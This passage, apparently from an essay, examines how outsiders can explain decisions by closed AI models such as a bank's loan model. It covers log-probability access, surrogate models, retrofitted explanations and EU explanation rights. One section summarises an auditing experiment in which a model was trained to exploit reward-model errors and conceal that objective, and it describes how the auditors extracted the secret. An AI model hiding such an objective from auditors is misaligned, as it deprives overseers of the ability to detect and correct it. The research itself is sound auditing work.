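A confident model is even harder to measure this way. If it approves with probability 0.999, the chance of seeing no refusals in 1,600 answers is $0.999^{1600} \approx 0.20$, and the auditor then has no estimate of the log-odds. Log-probabilities help less with a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run. The auditor still has to sample many runs.

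### What companies let outsiders see

*Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper by Chlenski and colleagues at Meta, had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because, according to the paper, neither gives users any log-probabilities.

For GPT-5 this seems too sweeping. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 all returned the log-probability of the token the model chose. An auditor who wants to compare "approve" with "refuse" needs log-probabilities for at least two tokens. When users requested more than one, GPT-5.1 returned up to five and the other three produced server errors, though a later post reports that GPT-5.4 returned 20 while its smaller version failed. The original GPT-5 models rejected requests for log-probabilities with a message that reasoning models don't support them. Users in another thread,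 *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, trace this restriction back to o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. These are users' experiments, not official documentation, though OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that parameter support varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

One user also reports that earlier GPT-5 models accepted only one sampling setting, which limited each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 98 per cent of the probability. If so, counting answers would have failed too, because an auditor would never see a refusal with a probability of 0.01 if approval had the other 0.99, however often she asked.

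Google first opened this access and then withdrew it for newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform and claimed that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." That was an exaggeration, since log-probabilities show how a model divided its probability between tokens but not why. A user later complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that two preview models had stopped returning them that day. A developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug. The reply on Google's forum said that the change was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

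The first premise is therefore even more accurate for outsiders than it appears, but this adds little support for the conclusion. Closed internals are the argument's reason for relying on queries, but companies have also been reducing what a query returns.

An outsider also can't be sure that she is querying a single model. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access doesn't let her study a system's input and output filters separately from the rest. If a filter blocks an applicant's letter before the language model reads it, she will still find sentences whose deletion changes the answer, but those sentences explain why the filter blocked the letter.

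*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* nevertheless makes a good case for black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have, because query results are evidence about the specific system under audit and accurately reflect how it would behave in practice. This is true for the inputs the auditor tries. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor's conclusions depend on which inputs she thought of, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's outputs on them without fixing the reasoning behind those outputs.

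### An auditing game with four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that seems to show what outsiders are missing. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams with different levels of access to find it.

The secret concerned *reward models*, which imitate human judgement to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers listed 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on invented documents that presented these errors as real, and rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also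 trained it not to admit to this objective.

The teams had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. Leave-one-out, which deletes parts of the prompt, would show that the request for a poem mattered, but not why the model added those verses. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to the supposed errors of reward models and name more than 90 per cent of those errors.

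| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder and queries | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Queries and keyword searches | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | API only | None | Over 70 | Failed |

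Team 4 found fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. Team 3 never used the weights, so Team 4's result doesn't show that auditors need a model's internals. Team 3's members wrote the beginning of the model's answer, as a private note about what not to mention, and let the model continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which came from the invented documents. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it found the documents by luck, through an invented name that recurred in them.

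Sorting the teams by what they actually used makes the problem clearer:

| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| Used the internals | Teams 1 and 2 succeeded | No team |
| Only queried the model | Team 3 succeeded | Team 4 failed |

Nobody tried to solve the game with the internals but without the data, so the experiment can't show whether the internals can make up for a lack of data. Among the teams that had the data, those that used the internals were no more likely to succeed than the one that didn't. Team 3 was slower than Team 1 but faster than Team 2. Teams 1 and 2 were going to be one team, but were split after a researcher in New York made the key discovery in 90 minutes, before most colleagues in California were awake.

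The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 suggests that access to the training data explains their different results. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, calls this access crucial. But Team 4's researchers came from outside Anthropic, the teams differed in size and hours worked, and each played only once. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. The data was also unusually helpful because some documents spelled out exactly what was wrong with the model. Real training data may contain no such documents.

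Teams 1 and 2 depended on the data too, because they interpreted each feature by reading the training texts that activated it. Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours, looked through the active features, and found one whose activating texts were the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later searched the training data with the same sentence, using a small separate model that ranks texts by similarity of meaning. One of the invented documents ranked 20th, although only 1 in 10,000 documents in the main training set was invented. So Team 1 could probably have won without looking inside the model.

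A follow-up test gives better evidence for internals. An auditor who searches the training data for texts similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate in it finds more recipes. But while the model writes the recipe, features related to reward-model errors are active alongside the ones about cooking. According to Anthropic's summary, switching these features on and off shows that they cause the model to add chocolate. Marks and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself. For some of the behaviours, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely, and they didn't know why. They found the right features most reliably by making large changes and ignoring whether the effect was positive or negative. This supports the claim that the features affect the behaviour, but it is far from explaining how they do so.

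The game may also have been too easy for anyone who relied on queries. Marks and colleagues got around the model's secrecy by making it write in a voice other than the assistant's. When it wrote both sides of a conversation, the simulated user revealed something about the reward-model errors in 1.2 per cent of samples. When it completed a text about the assistant, the rate was 11.4 per cent. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. After they trained it to withstand interrogation, both rates fell to almost zero. A loan model probably has no such training, so this matters more for someone who suspects a model of hiding something than for the refused applicant.

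### Tools that someone has to train

Sheshadri and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to their modified version. Among the 20 features most active at the point where the assistant begins its answer, one also activated whenever the model exploited a supposed reward-model error, for example by quoting a country's population or recommending a film. The feature also activated on the invented documents.

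If a sparse autoencoder still works after fine-tuning, one public tool can serve a base model and many of the versions that companies build from it, so the need for new tools is less of an obstacle than it seems. But the analyst has to recheck the labels. In the original Llama, the same feature was active mainly on texts about chemistry and technology, so anyone who trusted a label based on those texts would have missed the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, and they aren't sure that the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

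Training these tools can take a lot of computation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models, took about 15 per cent as much computation to train as the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The collection covers many layers and several model sizes, so an analyst who needs only one layer can use far less. In their follow-up tests, Marks and colleagues used a single sparse autoencoder with a million features, trained on the activations of one middle layer.

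The texts used to train the tool also affect what it can find. For the game, Anthropic's researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on texts that came 96.6 per cent from the main set of training data, with the rest mostly conversations. They were later surprised to find that leaving out the conversations gave better features for the reward-model errors. So two analysts using the same model and method might see different features because they trained their tools on slightly different texts.

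### Who can look inside a closed model

Developers can use every method on their own models, including transcoders like the one Anthropic trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the premise would be false if it were about what anyone, including the developer, can explain. But the applicant would have to take the company's word for the result. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods, because readers can't judge an audit's results without knowing them. A company that explains its own model should disclose the same things.

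Customers can also choose an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A bank that values explanations could therefore have access to every weight and activation, though usually not to the training data, and give up only a few months of progress. Internal-access methods thus apply to few of the models in use partly because customers choose closed ones. If a bank has already used a closed model to refuse an applicant, an open model can only stand in for it when explaining that decision.

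Outside evaluators could in principle study the internals of closed models too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. At the highest level, evaluators would have full access to activations, gradients and logits, could fine-tune the model in their own way, and could examine its input and output filters. They would probably also need more than 20 working days. According to the paper, no external evaluators had piloted white-box access to a closed model as of January 2026.

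In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. How much this adds will depend on how much access the evaluators get to the models' internals. An evaluator who works inside the company but has only API access cannot patch activations, just as Team 4 could not.

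Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the Commission lacks the information to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. This wording seems broad enough to cover activations and gradients, though it doesn't mention them. Source code without the weights would reveal little about why a model gave a particular answer. Only the Commission has this power, so a loan applicant can't use it to find out why a model rejected his application.

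## Can explainable training reach systems already in use?

Full access to a model's weights lets an evaluator study them, but it doesn't give the model a concept layer or a readable circuit. Those come from training, which a deployed model has already finished. This is the basis for the second premise of the argument by elimination, that explainable training leaves out deployed systems.

The premise is hard to dispute if read literally. It is less clear how much of a built-in explanation engineers can add without changing the old weights, or how many people need an explanation of the old model specifically.

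### Why retraining produces a different model

Suppose a bank's records show the number of late payments $a$ and the number of open debts $b$ for each past borrower, and the two numbers happen to be equal for everyone on file. The bank lends at a score of 0.5 or above. The old model learned the first of these rules, and a replacement trained on the same records learns the second:

$$f_{\text{old}} = 1 - 0.5a, \qquad f_{\text{new}} = 1 - 0.5b.$$

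The old and new models give every past borrower the same score, so the bank can't tell them apart by testing them on its records. But an applicant with two late payments and no open debts gets 0 from the old model and 1 from the new one. An applicant with two late payments and two open debts gets 0 from both. If this second applicant had no late payments, she would have scored 1 on the old model and still 0 on the new one. If the bank uses the new model to explain why the old one refused her, she will pay off debts that did not affect the old model's score.

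Real records are rarely this tidy. Still, as Madsen and colleagues point out, even two runs of the same training recipe can produce equally accurate models that work differently inside. Explainable training also changes the recipe, for example by adding a concept loss or removing most of the connections.

The new model's explanation isn't evidence about why the old one refused the applicant, but that is no reason to keep the old model. If the new one would approve her, the bank can invite her to reapply.

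### Adding a concept layer afterwards

Engineers can try to make only the last step of an existing network readable. In a *post-hoc concept bottleneck*, a method from the early 2020s, they train a linear probe for each concept, then fit a new final layer that predicts the outcome from the probes' scores alone. The network's earlier layers keep their old weights.

Let $h$ be the activation vector that the old final layer reads, and $w$ that layer's weights, so that the old score is $h \cdot w$. If the concept directions $v_j$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the score splits into

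$$h \cdot w = \sum_j (h \cdot v_j)(v_j \cdot w) + \varepsilon \cdot w,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of $h$ that the concepts miss. Say there is one concept, "guarantor", with $h \cdot v = 3$ and $v \cdot w = 0.5$, and the missed part contributes $-2$. The old score is $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, and the bank refuses anyone below zero. A final layer that sees only the guarantor score, and gives it the same weight as before, would produce 1.5 and approve the loan.

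So the retrofit can change decisions. If the bank uses the retrofitted model to make decisions, it is using a new model, even though most of the weights are old. If the old final layer still makes the decisions, the bottleneck is a surrogate.

The engineers can also keep the old final layer and use the equation to explain it. This leaves the deployed model unchanged, and the arithmetic is as exact as in Steerling's concept layer. But nobody trained this network to make its decisions through the named concepts. By Guide Labs' measure of coverage, the guarantor accounts for only $1.5/3.5$, or 43 per cent, of the total contribution. The explanation is post-hoc, although it has the same form as a built-in one, and if the remainder is large, the applicant may learn little from it.

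The probes may also be less accurate than concepts learned during training, as they were in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment. Later designs deal more directly with the information that named concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues describe concept bottleneck generative models (2024), which, like Steerling, have a second channel for unnamed concepts. Engineers could add such a channel to a finished network, but the network's own activations would change only if they trained the network too.

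### Answering and explaining from the same code

A language model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, try to fix this by fine-tuning. Their model $M$ first writes a short code $R$ for the input $x$. It then produces the answer $A$ and the explanation $E$ in separate runs, each from the same input and code:

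$$R = M(x), \qquad A = M(x, R, \text{answer}), \qquad E = M(x, R, \text{explain}).$$

Because the model doesn't see the answer while it writes the explanation, it can't simply invent reasons for whatever it answered.

One of their tasks is to decide whether to issue a mortgage. In one example, the applicant has an income of $83,000 and wants to borrow about 92 per cent of the property's value. The code is 1,0,0,0,1, where the first four digits represent comparisons and the last represents the outcome. The explanation puts the code into words: the loan-to-value ratio is above 79 per cent, the income is below $110,000, the applicant is no older than 34, and the debt-to-income ratio is at most 40 per cent, so the bank issues the mortgage.

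Cahlik and colleagues fine-tuned five existing language models on 2,000 inputs per task and tested them on 200. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In each task, the models had to imitate a known rule, so the researchers could check every answer and every step. One was the mortgage rule, which the researchers wrote and applied to real US applications. The others were a random decision tree with seven levels and a weighted sum of eight numbers.

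When the models had to imitate a decision tree without the code, their explanations reached the right outcome at least 97 per cent of the time, but their direct answers were right only about half the time. The explanations described the tree accurately, while the models were more or less guessing the answers. Explanation and answer agreed in 44 to 51 per cent of cases.

With the code, the answers and explanations agreed in at least 99 per cent of cases for all five models. The answers improved to between 72 and 88 per cent correct, while the explanations became less accurate, falling to about the same level. Someone who receives a wrong decision needs an explanation that contains the mistake, so this drop is not a step backwards. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the researchers compared all seven intermediate decisions and found that the explanation repeated every error in the code.

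The model still sees the original input when it answers, so it could ignore the code. To test whether it does, Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped digits in Llama's codes. Almost all the changes carried over into the answers and explanations, which is good evidence that the model copies from the code. However, the last digit of the code is already the outcome, so a model that copies only that digit into its answer would pass even if the earlier digits were unrelated to it.

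Retrofitting a system this way produces a new model. On the mortgage task, Llama answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly when the researchers fine-tuned it without the code, and 98.5 per cent with it. If both versions were tested on the same 200 applications, at least 29 applicants would have received a different decision. The new model would make more accurate decisions for future applicants, but it can't explain the earlier decisions that it would have made differently.

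The experiment also didn't start with a language model already in use for making decisions. If a bank fine-tuned a model on its old system's decisions and used it only to explain them, the model would be a surrogate for the old system. Cahlik and colleagues suggest extending the method to general-purpose assistants, but those have no known rule from which to write the codes and explanations for training.

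### OpenAI's bridges

Gao and colleagues leave an existing small dense model unchanged and train a readable, weight-sparse model whose computations should correspond to the dense model's, layer by layer. A *bridge* connects the two models before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Its encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder translates them back.

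The sparse model learns to predict text as usual, and the bridges learn to translate activations accurately between it and the original model. Training also includes mixed runs, which start in one model, translate the activations at a bridge, and finish in the other. The researchers adjust the sparse model until the mixed runs predict nearly the same next tokens as the original. The sparse model therefore has to correspond to the original at every layer, whereas a decision tree fitted to a model's answers only has to reproduce its output.

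The decoder $D$ is linear, which makes it possible to translate a change on its own. If the researchers change the sparse activations $s$ by $\delta$, the translation changes by

$$D(s + \delta) - D(s) = D\delta,$$

whatever $s$ was. They can therefore add $D\delta$ to the dense model's activations and leave the rest of its state alone.

The researchers ran two such tests on a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave it Python code containing a string that opened with a double quotation mark. One channel in the sparse model records the type of mark. They moved this channel towards its value for a single mark, translated the change, and added it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

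In Python, "while True" must be followed by a colon and "return True" by a new line. For the second test, Gao and colleagues trained another sparse model with bridges to the same dense model, and found a channel that responds to lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while". Moving this channel made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker. They describe this as partially editing the model's representation.

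The sparse model is a surrogate, and the deployed model's weights stay the same. It is better than most surrogates because researchers can test a hypothesis from it in the dense model, which gives evidence about the model people use. But so far the evidence comes from two hand-picked channels in one tiny model, and Gao and colleagues call it preliminary. Changing one channel also doesn't show that the dense model follows the rest of the sparse circuit.

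Bridges probably come closest to bringing explainable training to an existing system, but they need a sparse model, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense one. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a frontier model fully this way. They suggest training bridged models only on narrow, important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Even that requires the dense model's activations, so outsiders can't do it for a closed model.

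### Waiting for the next model

The main reply to the second premise is that it concerns only the systems in use today. Companies replace their models and could build explanations into the next ones, so fixed weights seem like a short-lived problem, especially for language models. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading language model between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept its place for about seven weeks.

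That number is an imperfect guide to how quickly systems in use are replaced. A model that loses the lead stays in use wherever customers have built products on it. The count also includes cases where the lead passes from one company's model to another's, so it measures competition between developers more than how quickly users switch. And a new model has built-in explanations only if its developer chooses to include them. Steerling shows that a company can train a concept layer into a language model of moderate size, but the leading models are still opaque.

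Institutions that score people often replace their models much more slowly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy or guarantee a large share of US mortgages, relied on the Classic FICO credit score for well over a decade before their regulator approved two replacements in 2022. Waiting for an explainable successor to such a system could leave borrowers without explanations for years.

Whether the successor model's explanation is enough depends on what the applicant wants. If she plans to reapply, she needs to know how the successor will score her application, and an explanation of the old model could mislead her. A regulator concerned with future decisions can also ask the bank to switch to a model with built-in explanations. But if the applicant wants to contest last year's refusal, the bank has to explain the model it used to make that decision.

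### Contesting a past decision

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in court documents, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court and argued that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

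In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. CK had trouble getting the ruling enforced, and a court in Vienna eventually asked the EU's highest court what she was entitled to. The Vienna court also noticed that the agency's information seemed to be false, because the score it had sent her showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

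In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025) held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave no such right. The Court requires the company to explain, concisely and in terms that are easy to understand, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, and the company can't refuse to explain because the process is too complex.

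The Court didn't discuss surrogates or retrained models, but an explanation of a replacement model would seem to fail the "actually applied" test, however clear it was, because the company never applied that model to the customer. A surrogate could help the company prepare the explanation if the company can show that the surrogate describes what the original model did. The Court also held that the agency must explain the difference between the score it sent CK and the actual result.

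For credit assessments, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce one by querying the old model. To that extent, the judgment supports the argument's conclusion. But the Court left the national court to decide whether such an explanation is enough, and CK's case shows why she might want more than the company's own assurance.

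An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that, as a check, the agency disclose its formula, the data and values it had used for CK, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not make this list a general requirement. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria can't make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

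More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling of 2019 and the judgment of 2025. At a median tenure of seven weeks, the leading language model would have changed about 40 times. Rapid turnover therefore weakens the second premise for future decisions, but it also causes problems for the argument's conclusion, because nobody can query a model that no longer exists. A bank that wants to explain old decisions has to keep the old weights, the applicant's data as the model received them, and any software that processed the data first. If it used a supplier's model through an API, it depends on the supplier to keep that exact version available. A bank that used a points system would only need to keep the completed scorecard.

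### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is broader in one respect, because it also covers final decisions that a person made on the basis of an AI system's output. The system's use must be listed as high-risk in Annex III, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness, though Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure uses listed there. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

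Under Article 86, an applicant can ask the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These explanations might not explain the model itself. A bank might say that its officer relied mainly on a low score and that high debts were the main reason for refusal, without describing how the model calculated the score. The bank also has to explain decisions involving a model that it may have bought and can't inspect.

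Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) amended the Act that summer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendments postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), officials discussing the proposed amendments said that Article 86 might formally apply during such a delay but would have no practical effect, because no systems would yet be classified as high-risk. If the same reasoning holds for the adopted amendments, a refused applicant can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027 and has to use the GDPR until then.

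Older systems may be exempt for longer. In its 2024 form, the Act exempted operators of most high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changed significantly. If the exemption also covers Article 86, a bank could avoid the duty to explain by keeping its old model, but would take on that duty if it switched to one that is easier to explain.

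## Does a surrogate that gives the same answers reason the same way?

A bank that keeps its old model can still fit a surrogate to it and explain the surrogate. According to the third premise of the argument by elimination, the surrogate may give the same answers as the old model for different reasons. This is possible, but the argument depends on how often it happens and whether an analyst can tell when it has.

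### Two models that agree on 95 applicants

Suppose a bank has records of 100 applicants. Fifty have a high income and own a home, 45 have neither, three have only a high income, and two have only a home. The bank's model approves everyone with a high income. The surrogate approves every homeowner. They make the same decision for 95 of the 100 applicants.

An analyst now changes one feature at a time. Changing an applicant's income always changes the target's decision and never the surrogate's, while changing home ownership does the reverse. So the two models rely on different features for all 100 applicants, including the 95 on whom they agree. If an applicant with a low income and no home follows the surrogate's explanation, she will buy a home and reapply, and the target will refuse her again.

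A decision tree fitted to the target's decisions wouldn't make this mistake if it had data on both income and ownership, because splitting on income matches all 100 decisions. The surrogate could use ownership instead if the analyst had no income data, or if someone had trained it separately on repayment records. An analyst who looked at the five disagreements rather than the 95 per cent average would notice the problem, because the target follows income in all five.

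Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons are more closely related than the premise suggests, at least if "reasons" means the inputs that the output depends on. Let $T$ be the target, $S$ the surrogate, $x$ the real application and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one. The attributions are $a_T = T(x) - T(\tilde{x})$ and $a_S = S(x) - S(\tilde{x})$, so

$$|a_S - a_T| \le |S(x) - T(x)| + |S(\tilde{x}) - T(\tilde{x})|.$$

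A surrogate that matches the target on both the real and the altered application must also match the attribution. The models in the example disagree on reasons only because few applicants in the bank's records have one feature without the other. A high score on altered applications is therefore good evidence that a surrogate shares the target's reasons, while a high score on past records is only weak evidence.

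### Race and COMPAS

ProPublica may have run into this problem when it inferred from a linear model that COMPAS depended on race. As Rudin objected, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history.

An invented example shows how these two facts can mislead a linear model. Suppose a tool gives a risk score of 1 to anyone aged 20 and 0 to anyone aged 40 or 60. In the records, everyone in group A is 40, while group B contains people aged 20 and 60. An analyst fits a linear model and gets

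$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{age}}{40} + \frac{1}{2}B,$$

where $B$ is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. For a 20-year-old in group B this gives $1 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, and it gives 0 for everyone else on file. The surrogate matches every score exactly, but it adds half a point for belonging to group B, and the tool never considers the group. The risk falls between 20 and 40 and then stays flat, which a straight line can't do, so the group term makes up the difference.

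A single query about a 40-year-old in group B would reveal the error, because the tool would return 0 and the linear model would return $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Outsiders couldn't run such a test on COMPAS without access to it. Rudin's objection shows that ProPublica's inference was unreliable, but it doesn't show that COMPAS didn't use race. A tool that never uses race can still treat one group worse on average, as the invented tool does by giving high scores only to people in group B.

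### Why eleven language models agree more than their attributions do

Chlenski and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on using open language models as stand-ins for closed ones. Their eleven models are four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llamas, two GPTs and one Gemini. None of these models was trained to copy another, so the results are weaker evidence about trees and other surrogates that analysts fit to a target.

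Both measures use $r^2$, the squared correlation. It is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line rescaling of the other's would account for. If $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ lists a model's log-odds for all the BoolQ prompts, and $\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}$ lists the changes after each deletion, then

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\boldsymbol{\ell}_S, \boldsymbol{\ell}_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_S, \Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_T).$$

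If the income and ownership models' decisions count as 1 and 0, their prediction fidelity is 0.81 and their attribution fidelity is practically zero.

The language models' results were less extreme. Over all 55 pairs, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in every pair. The medians were slightly lower (0.669 and 0.404) when one model was open and the researchers reached the other through an API, which is the case that matters to an outside auditor. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B were the most similar pair on both measures, at 0.956 and 0.826.

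Whether 0.451 is low depends on what scores are realistic. Even the same closed model can return different numbers from run to run, which limits how well two models can agree. From repeated runs, Chlenski and colleagues estimated that the noisiest pair could reach at most 0.913. They also estimated how much two models would agree if they didn't respond to what a passage says. To do this, they shuffled one model's attributions among segments that had the same role and position in the prompt, and for which the two models had given the same combination of answers. The shuffled score was still 0.175, mainly because deleting the question pushes almost any model away from its answer. For sentences of the passage alone, the shuffled score was only 0.017, while the real one was 0.404. Together, these comparisons show that the models share some of their reasons, but far from all.

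Median attribution fidelity was much lower, at 0.168, when the researchers deleted one word at a time, although prediction fidelity was practically the same. Noise can't explain the drop, because the open models return the same numbers on every run and their median fell just as sharply, from 0.399 to 0.165. An auditor might therefore trust an open model to identify an important sentence, but not the important word in it.

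The pattern also holds beyond BoolQ. Prediction fidelity was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven settings, which included other reading and reasoning tasks.

### What happens when the correct answer is held fixed

Part of this gap comes from how the measures work. Suppose two models are given four prompts whose correct answer is "true", and their log-odds (first model, second model) are $(3,3)$, $(3,5)$, $(5,3)$ and $(5,5)$. One model's confidence doesn't predict the other's, so $r^2$ is 0. If we add four "false" prompts with the same numbers but negative signs, $r^2$ over all eight prompts rises to 0.89, because both models give positive log-odds to the "true" prompts and negative log-odds to the "false" ones. The score then mostly reflects that both models answer correctly.

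Attributions don't get the same boost, because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels any constant difference between "true" and "false" prompts. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both measures for one correct answer at a time:

| BoolQ prompts | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
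| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap almost disappears for "true" prompts and reverses slightly for "false" prompts. When both models also answer correctly, attribution fidelity is much higher than prediction fidelity. Chlenski and colleagues treat the last comparison as a diagnostic because it includes only prompts where both models' log-odds have the same sign.

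These results weaken the claim that language models agree on answers but not on reasons. When both models answer correctly, their attributions to sentences match more closely than their confidence does. But this does little to strengthen the case for surrogates. Prediction fidelity fell a lot, and attribution fidelity rose only to between 0.5 and 0.6, which leaves much of the variation in the target's attributions unexplained.

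Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, the rankings by the two measures correlated at 0.94. An auditor with five candidate models can reasonably start with the one whose answers best match the target's, as long as she doesn't treat its prediction fidelity score as a measure of how well its explanations will match.

### Similar attention, different attributions

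An auditor might look for better evidence in the models' attention patterns, which people often read as a sign of which text is important to a transformer's answer. Chlenski and colleagues averaged each open model's attention to each segment of the prompt just before it answered. The results were very similar across models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen had a similar pattern, although its answers and attributions were unlike those of any other model.

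But attention barely predicted attributions. The median $r^2$ between an open model's attention and another model's attributions was 0.002. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because attention is never negative, while deleting a sentence can push an answer either way. When the researchers looked only at the size of the effect, average attention explained about 20 per cent of the variation, and 12 to 14 per cent for passage sentences.

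They also measured how far each deletion moved a model's final internal vector. These distances were usually strongly correlated between two open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.843. Much of this correlation has little to do with the text's content, since deleting an instruction moves every model's vector a long way. For passage sentences alone, the median fell to 0.599. Still, the distance in one model explained 42.5 per cent of the variation in the size of another model's attributions for those sentences. So an open model's internals can partly indicate how much a sentence influences another model, but attention is a poor indicator.

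Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access–validity inversion". Attention patterns, which require full access, look the most alike across models, but they reveal less about what drives the target's answer than deletions, which an outsider can make through an API.

### When an open model can explain GPT-4o

An auditor can't tell from a median over thousands of prompts which individual explanations to trust. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and looked for signs of when the surrogate would work.

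The best sign was how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on one sentence in the passage. To measure this, the researchers deleted each sentence in turn and ranked prompts by the largest resulting drop in the log-odds of Qwen's answer. This ranking requires no output from GPT-4o.

Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence on 82 per cent of prompts in the top third and 47 per cent of the rest. In the top third, random guessing would have been right 29 per cent of the time, and picking the sentence with the most words in common with the question, 63 per cent. Two models behind APIs typically agreed on 78 per cent of the same prompts, so 82 per cent is about as good as one could expect from any other model. Llama 3.1 8B worked almost as well as Qwen.

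For all twelve combinations of surrogate and target, the surrogate's most influential sentence matched the target's no more often when the surrogate was confident. A model can be highly confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

The method works best when the answer is "true", because one sentence in the passage usually states the fact. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deleting a sentence can't show that. In the top third, the most influential sentence matched 80 to 90 per cent of the time when Qwen answered "true" and 53 to 68 per cent when it answered "false".

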